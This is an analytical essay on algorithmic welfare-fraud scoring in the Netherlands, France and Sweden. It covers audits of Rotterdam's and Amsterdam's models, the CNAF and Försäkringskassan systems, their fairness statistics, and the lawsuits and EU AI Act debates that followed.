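Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, so the 2023 investigation cannot have been the cause. Yet the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, claims that the investigation eventually forced the city to suspend the model. The city government told its council that it had last used the model in 2021 (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). Lighthouse's own methodology dates the pause to mid-2021, and WIRED's article dates it to late 2021.

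The public criticism before the pause came from the city's own auditors. In April 2021, Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") found that welfare recipients could not learn what part the algorithm played in their selection, and that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city also did not routinely check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

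Four days after the report came out, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), both parties to the SyRI lawsuit, used it to demand an immediate halt. They reminded councillors that in 2019 a majority of them had wanted to continue with SyRI in Bloemhof and Hillesluis, and that the mayor had stopped it because he doubted it was lawful. They argued that the SyRI ruling and the childcare benefits scandal had shown that automated lists of risky citizens were not harmless.

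Members of parliament also asked how the model related to the SyRI ruling. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), state secretary Raymond Knops answered that the auditors shared the court's concerns, especially about transparency and validation. He left the decision to the city. He also passed on the city's assurance that the input contained no protected characteristics "such as nationality", which was misleading because the model used gender.

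Critics thus drew arguments from the two cases, but the city gave a different reason for the pause. It told Lighthouse that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. The city had been less candid in public, where the responsible alderman, Richard Moti, insisted in the same year that there was no bias in the input or the output.

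### How Rotterdam and the Dutch public responded

Rotterdam largely accepted Lighthouse's findings in 2023. It said it had reached similar conclusions, and that no such model could be entirely free of bias or the appearance of it. It now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. De Rotte said in the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), another of the WIRED stories, that the city was choosing people for investigation at random while it worked on a new model. By September 2023 it had paused work on the new model too. The investigation may have contributed to the pause, but the timing alone does not prove it.

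The public reaction was fairly muted. Leon Ingelse, a data scientist who followed it for Global Voices' *Undertones*, a newsletter about media narratives, found most of the discussion in comment sections. Some people defended algorithms as efficient even if biased. Others called for an end to discriminatory AI, and many praised Rotterdam for at least sharing its model. Ingelse suggested that the Dutch might be tired of the subject after the childcare benefits scandal. If so, the scandal made Lighthouse's findings easier to understand but less surprising.

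The investigation had some effect in the city council. In May 2024 the council adopted Soytekin's motion *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), which cited a story that the local magazine Vers Beton had published as part of the investigation. The motion asked the city to make clear that re-examinations were not fraud investigations, to monitor how people experienced them and to help with forms. The response in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024) was modest, consisting of a leaflet in simple Dutch and a feedback survey starting in 2025.

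### Was the bias older than the algorithm?

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) think the audit's account starts too late. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, they argue that the model continued a much older suspicion of migrant mothers. They trace it to the welfare cuts that began in the 1970s and to state-funded research from that time, which linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and dependence on welfare. They see the childcare benefits scandal as part of the same history.

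They then look for these ideas in the model's variables, which included a mother's age at the birth of her first child, the number of her children and the length of her relationship. They argue that anyone who knew the history could have seen the problem before the city used the model, whereas an audit like Lighthouse's usually comes after people have suffered harm.

Their argument explains well why officials collected such data and thought them relevant. It is less convincing as a replacement for testing. The list ranks variables by how much the model relied on them, but does not show whether they raised or lowered the score. Relationship status looks suspicious on paper, for example, but Lighthouse found that being single had little effect. (The chapter's abstract also repeats the mistake about the suspension, dating it to 2023, though a table in the chapter correctly gives 2021.)

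### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid a repeat of these cases. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. "We've learned from the things that happened before us," Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters. Their article lists the childcare benefits scandal, Rotterdam's model and the fraud scorecard among earlier Dutch failures, but not SyRI.

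Lighthouse wrote in its 2023 methodology that the extent of the algorithm's role in the childcare benefits scandal "remains unclear". *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse's later introduction to the Amsterdam story, gives the algorithm a "leading role". The earlier wording fits the evidence better.

Smart Check was much simpler than Rotterdam's model. It used 15 variables, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets officials see how each variable affects a score. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and to save €2.4 million a year.

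The city consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The developers dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticism, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, attributed the opposition to emotion: "They were very scared there was going to be another scandal." But de Koning joined the project after the council had withdrawn, and the reasons the council gave in its letter concerned rights and proportionality. His remark is better evidence of how the scandal affected officials' view of their critics than of what the critics thought.

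Amsterdam also allowed a better audit than Rotterdam had. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and returned the totals. This meant trusting the city's figures, and officials could not reproduce all of their own earlier results exactly. But the data included whether each flagged application had really deserved investigation, so Lighthouse could now count errors by group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

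| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those who did not merit investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

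The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. This can happen when the proportion of applications that deserve investigation differs between groups. In these data, that proportion works out at about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, though past caseworkers' prejudices may have affected which applications were labelled as deserving investigation. When the proportions differ, adjusting the model generally cannot make all four measures equal. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

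When the city tried the original model on recent applications in 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Human caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. For Western applicants they did the reverse. This nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

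The city then used the reweighted model on almost 1,600 incoming applications from June to August 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. (Lighthouse's introduction wrongly dates this to autumn 2024.) The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

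Groot Wassink later told the council that a pilot with so much bias would have been hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He may have had the childcare benefits scandal in mind, but this is an inference.

### Did the safeguards work or was the idea wrong?

Smart Check can be read as a success for careful testing. The city set goals for the model, measured the results and stopped when they were bad. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it, and one fault looked easy to fix. The training data contained far more suspicious applications than the city normally received, so the threshold was probably too low, and raising it would have reduced the number of people flagged.

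Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project was wrong from the start. He argued that reweighting could balance the results for migrants as a whole and still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. He also doubts that a government has the right to use data about the past to judge what citizens will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that officials had followed many protocols without first getting a political decision on whether profiling was justified.

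The pilot showed that this model failed, and that removing bias from old data did not guarantee fair results on new applications. It is weaker evidence that the bias had reversed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the gap would have been about 22%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A longer pilot could have established whether the bias had reversed, but it could not have resolved de Zwart's objection to judging people by such predictions at all.

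Stopping Smart Check also did not give applicants a fair system. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

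## How were the Dutch cases used to explain welfare scoring elsewhere in Europe?

Lighthouse chose where to take *Suspicion Machines* based more on access to documents than on any Dutch precedent. In 2021, before Rotterdam handed over its trained model, Lighthouse and Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch asked for the source code of the French welfare algorithm. According to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, the agency blacked out the variables and an appeal failed, so Lighthouse looked elsewhere. It returned to France after campaigners won the release of older versions of the code.

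By the end of 2023 the series had also covered Spain, Denmark and Serbia. Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* lists the Spanish story as one about a secretive AI system for deciding who was shirking work. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), the complaint that began a lawsuit over the French algorithm, reports that Amnesty International has challenged Serbia's semi-automated Social Welfare Registry before the country's Constitutional Court.

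Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, flags likely fraudsters using algorithms it developed with the pensions company ATP. Computer Weekly's description of the system is based on a 2024 report by Amnesty, which concluded that the system breached recipients' rights to privacy, equality and social security. One person told Amnesty that living with the threat of investigation was like "sitting at the end of the gun", according to an article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Such interviews are good evidence of how people experience the checks, but they do not measure whether the algorithm selects people unfairly.

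### France: the code without the outcomes

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients since 2010. Every month it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each of more than 13 million households, covering 32 million people. Households with high scores may get a home visit from an inspector, who can count the toothbrushes to guess how many people live there, question neighbours and go through bank records. The score prompts nearly seven in ten of these visits.

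The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the collective Changer de Cap campaigned for the release of the code. In December 2022, France's commission on access to documents agreed that CNAF should release old versions. The newspaper Le Monde then obtained the full code of the models used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020, and a heavily redacted copy of the current one. Le Monde and Lighthouse published the results in December 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains that the reporters focused on the 2014 model because it was the latest they could read in full.

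That model is a logistic regression with 33 variables. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and a formula turns the total into a score:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total points))

A total of zero gives a score of 0.5. The same number of points changes the score most in the middle of the scale and much less near the ends. In the 2014 model, for example, having been widowed, divorced or separated in the past 18 months multiplied the odds by 1.85. This raises a score of 0.5 to 0.65, but a score of 0.1 only to 0.17.

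CNAF had better training data than Rotterdam. It used an annual survey in which inspectors check about 10,500 randomly chosen recipients, so the data did not simply reflect earlier inspectors' suspicions. CNAF developed its current model in 2018 and rolled it out in 2020 to find overpayments of more than €600 that had lasted over six months, whether or not anyone had cheated.

To see who scored highly, Lighthouse and Le Monde fixed a few traits and let everything else vary. A family with a stable income scored 0.33 on average. A person who worked while receiving disability benefit scored 0.66, above the rough threshold of 0.6 for an investigation. The reporters calculated these averages from the formula rather than from real people's scores. They worked out the lowest and highest possible totals for each profile and averaged the formula's results across that range, treating every total in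 it as equally likely. They also did not know which traits tend to occur together in the population. However, CNAF's own figures for 2015 also show a disparity, since single-parent families' share of investigations was more than double their share of recipients.

Some of the scoring was arbitrary. A recipient who had last emailed CNAF three or four months earlier scored higher than one whose last email was more recent or older. This difference alone could push a score of 0.52 over the threshold.

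Since 2019 the current model had prompted more than 700,000 investigations. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, and in 17% CNAF owed the household money. Repayments averaged €821 across all investigations, or roughly €2,300 for each household that had to repay.

CNAF and its critics disagree about whether this makes the model effective. CNAF said that checks prompted by the score made up 6% of all checks and found almost 25% of the overpayments. La Quadrature du Net and its fellow claimants replied that these figures combine home visits with much less thorough paper checks. The score prompted 69% of home visits in 2021, but those visits recovered only 49% of the money recovered through home visits, or about €1,600 per visit, against €3,700 for the others. But the claimants do not say that the other visits were random, and if staff made them because of a specific suspicion, one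 would expect them to recover more. The comparison shows that CNAF has other good ways of finding overpayments, but not that the model is worse than chance.

CNAF told the reporters that it wanted to classify files by complexity. It said its variables had a statistical basis and that it used them "without discriminatory intent". Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that it had never audited any of its models for bias.

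### Sweden: the outcomes without the code

In Sweden, Lighthouse struggled to get information from the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), which has used machine learning to find suspected fraud since at least 2013, including among parents who claim a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse first requested information in October 2021, and over the next three years it sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) quotes an official who wrote of one reporter, "let's hope we are done with him!", apparently without noticing that the reporter was copied in. The agency also refused a test request for figures it had already published in its annual reports.

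Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead got the data from the agency's supervisor, the ISF, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. It recorded whether each person had made a mistake. The model had picked 5,082 of them for investigation, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

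The random group let the reporters estimate how often different people made mistakes. They applied six fairness tests, described in Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The table shows the results of three. Each number is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Selected despite having made no mistake | Selections that found a mistake |
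|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | more than 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | more than 3 | 1.09 |

The finding on women is the strongest. The model selected women more often than men, was wrong about them more often, and was right in a smaller share of the cases it selected, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. The other three groups are harder to judge. The model selected them far more often, but a larger share of those selections were right, and governments tend to prefer that measure. All four groups made up a larger share of the people selected than of the mistakes in the random sample. This may be partly because the model selected only about one applicant in 200, since selecting only the highest scores tends to exaggerate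 any real difference between groups.

The agency had since designed its own fairness check, which the 2017 model would have passed. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men were 44% of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall almost to 22%, or about 3.5 women for every man, and the model would still pass this step.

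The agency's estimate of fraud was also weak. The agency put wrongful payments of this benefit at SEK 1.3 billion a year and attributed SEK 800 million of that to deliberate fraud, but nobody had established what the parents in its sample intended. It counted any application with two or more wrong days as fraudulent. That rule classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraud, and a limit of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6%.

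The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision. The second claim is hard to accept, since the agency could delay a family's payments during the investigation. The age of the data is a better reason for caution, because the model may have changed after 2017. Without the model's code or inputs, nobody outside the agency could tell why it selected more women.

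### Who made the Dutch comparison?

Campaigners drew the comparison with the Dutch cases. Lighthouse's accounts of France and Sweden mention the Netherlands as a place where it had done earlier investigations and obtained code, but they don't mention SyRI or the childcare benefits scandal. Lighthouse traces the French system to a local experiment in Bordeaux and to the late 2000s, when Nicolas Sarkozy vowed to "punish fraudsters". Its summaries of the stories by Le Monde and Svenska Dagbladet mention no Dutch comparison either.

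Amnesty International was linking the Dutch case with welfare systems abroad by March 2024, when Amnesty International's *Global* (2024) criticised welfare technology "from Serbia, to India, to the Netherlands". On 27 November 2024, the day the Swedish investigation came out, Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) called for the Swedish system to stop. In this press release, Amnesty researcher David Nolan warned that Sweden might "sleepwalk towards a scandal similar to the one in the Netherlands". Nolan had ties to the investigation, since he had reviewed its methods and the series quotes him. Lighthouse's account quotes him on how hard it is to challenge a secret system but leaves out the Dutch comparison.

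In France, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations filed their complaint with the Council of State, the highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. In it, they cited neither the SyRI judgment nor the childcare benefits scandal, though they relied on Article 8 of the European Convention, as the SyRI claimants had done. They did include Lighthouse's French methodology as an exhibit, and they quoted its finding that a recently divorced parent on a low income would score 0.66 on average.

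The 15 organisations that sued over France's scoring algorithm may have left out SyRI because they had a stronger precedent. A Dutch district court's judgment does not bind French judges, whereas the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. ANAS's *15 organisations de la société civile attaquent l'algorithme de notation* (2024), the coalition's press release, calls the lawsuit a first against a public service's targeting algorithm. That can only be true of France, since the SyRI claimants had sued in 2018. Amnesty International's *France*, its own statement on the case, does cite its Dutch research as evidence that such systems collect too much data and often work badly.

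Lighthouse's description of the Dutch scandal changed between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 it wrote that the false accusations were "based in part" on an algorithm, and in 2023 that the algorithm's role "remains unclear". These statements are compatible, and the evidence supports both. In 2025 Lighthouse gave the algorithm a "leading role", which the evidence does not support, because laws, agencies and courts were also to blame.

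The comparison with other countries depends on what caused the Dutch scandal. If an algorithm had caused it, any country with a similar algorithm would be at risk of a similar scandal. If harsh repayment rules caused most of the harm, the risk depends on what happens to people after the algorithm selects them.

### How well does the comparison hold?

| Feature | Dutch childcare benefits | France | Sweden |
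|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality as an input | Yes | Not among the heaviest variables in the 2010 and 2014 models | Unknown |
| Cost of a mistake | The tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit | CNAF reclaims the overpayment | The agency may delay payment while it investigates |
| Presumption of intent | Default label for people with larger debts or benefits | Not part of the model, though critics say staff treat errors as fraud | Highest scorers went straight to fraud investigators |
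| People scored | Applicants for one benefit | 32 million people | Hundreds of thousands of applicants |
| Established harm | 43,753 recognised victims | Personal accounts and statistics on who faces checks | Personal accounts and unequal selection in 2017 |

Sweden resembles the Netherlands most in how it presumed that mistakes were intentional. The Swedish agency had a standard investigation that allowed for honest mistakes, but it automatically sent the people with the highest scores to the department for suspected crime, so a high score changed how investigators saw a parent before anyone had looked at the file. The Swedish model was also more likely to flag people with a foreign background, which is another similarity regardless of the inputs it used.

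The resemblance is weaker in France. The tests showed that disabled workers, single parents and people on low incomes were at a disadvantage, and Lighthouse had no data to test for ethnic origin. CNAF's model looks for overpayments of any kind, but a study CNAF commissioned found that inspectors tend to presume fraud when a score is high. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* also reports testimonies that officials reclassified honest errors as fraud, so the model's neutral aim may not protect people in practice.

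The comparison is most misleading on repayment, because no evidence from France or Sweden points to an all-or-nothing rule like the Dutch one. Repaying €2,300 can still be very hard for a household on minimum benefits, especially since CNAF can deduct it from other benefits. The number of people scored is also a poor measure of harm. France scored far more people than the Dutch tax authority did, but for most of them the score never leads to a check.

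SyRI is arguably a better comparison for the Swedish case than the childcare benefits scandal, which campaigners chose. The Swedish agency kept its model secret for the same reason the Dutch State had given for SyRI, that people would use the information to escape detection. The court in The Hague objected that this secrecy prevented anyone from checking whether the system was biased. That objection fits the Swedish case closely, and critics can make it without having to show that thousands of families have already been ruined.

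### What happened to the two systems?

Sweden's welfare agency stopped using its model in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Lighthouse's investigation prompted the data protection authority, IMY, to begin an inspection that June. The agency withdrew the model during the inspection, and IMY closed the case in November because any risk had ended, without banning the model or ruling on whether it was lawful. The agency said that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to resume because it now received absence data from employers. It did not give Lighthouse's reporting as a reason for the withdrawal.

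The French case was still pending in February 2026. In October 2025 the Defender of Rights, France's equality and rights ombudsman, had told the court that CNAF had not shown that its scoring was free of indirect discrimination. One dispute is whether the score amounts to an automated decision. CNAF produced figures showing that 37% of people who scored above 0.9 had no check in the following year, and took this as proof that humans decide. The claimants replied in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* that the share of people checked rises with the score, from 28% of those between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% of those above 0.9. Both sets of figures are correct, and they show that the score strongly affects who is checked but does not fully determine it. The judges have to decide whether that influence is enough to make the score an automated decision.

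CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on the 15th. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations had joined the case by then and that a hearing was expected that spring. Publishing the code answers part of the complaint about secrecy, but the claimants want the court to end the scoring altogether. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that they were also still asking for the code of the previous model, which was in use when they sued.

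The AI Act, in force since August 2024, may restrict welfare scoring in two ways. It bans "social scoring", but Amnesty complained in 2024 that the definition was too vague to tell whether the French or Swedish system fell under it. It also classes AI that authorities use to determine access to essential benefits as high-risk. Authorities must meet technical and transparency requirements for these systems, and assess the risks to people's rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Swedish agency said it withdrew its model because of the Act, although the Act's main requirements for such systems did not yet apply.

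Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) goes further than the Act and calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. It describes systems in nine countries, including the Netherlands, France, Sweden and Denmark. Amnesty argues that data about people always reflect past inequality, that officials cannot reliably measure someone's risk of committing fraud, and that profiling judges people by their resemblance to others instead of by what they have done. In 2024 Amnesty relied on statistical fairness tests to condemn the Swedish model. It now calls such tests a limited tool, and its new argument would apply even to a model that passed them.

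The argument about resemblance is the hardest to answer with better engineering, because every predictive model compares people with others. The argument about measurement is less decisive in France, where the model looks for overpayments, which inspectors can verify. A ban would not settle how agencies should choose whom to check. The French claimants suggest random checks, or criteria that people draw up from known patterns of serious fraud. CNAF's own ethics working group noted in November 2025 that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, according to minutes CNAF published.
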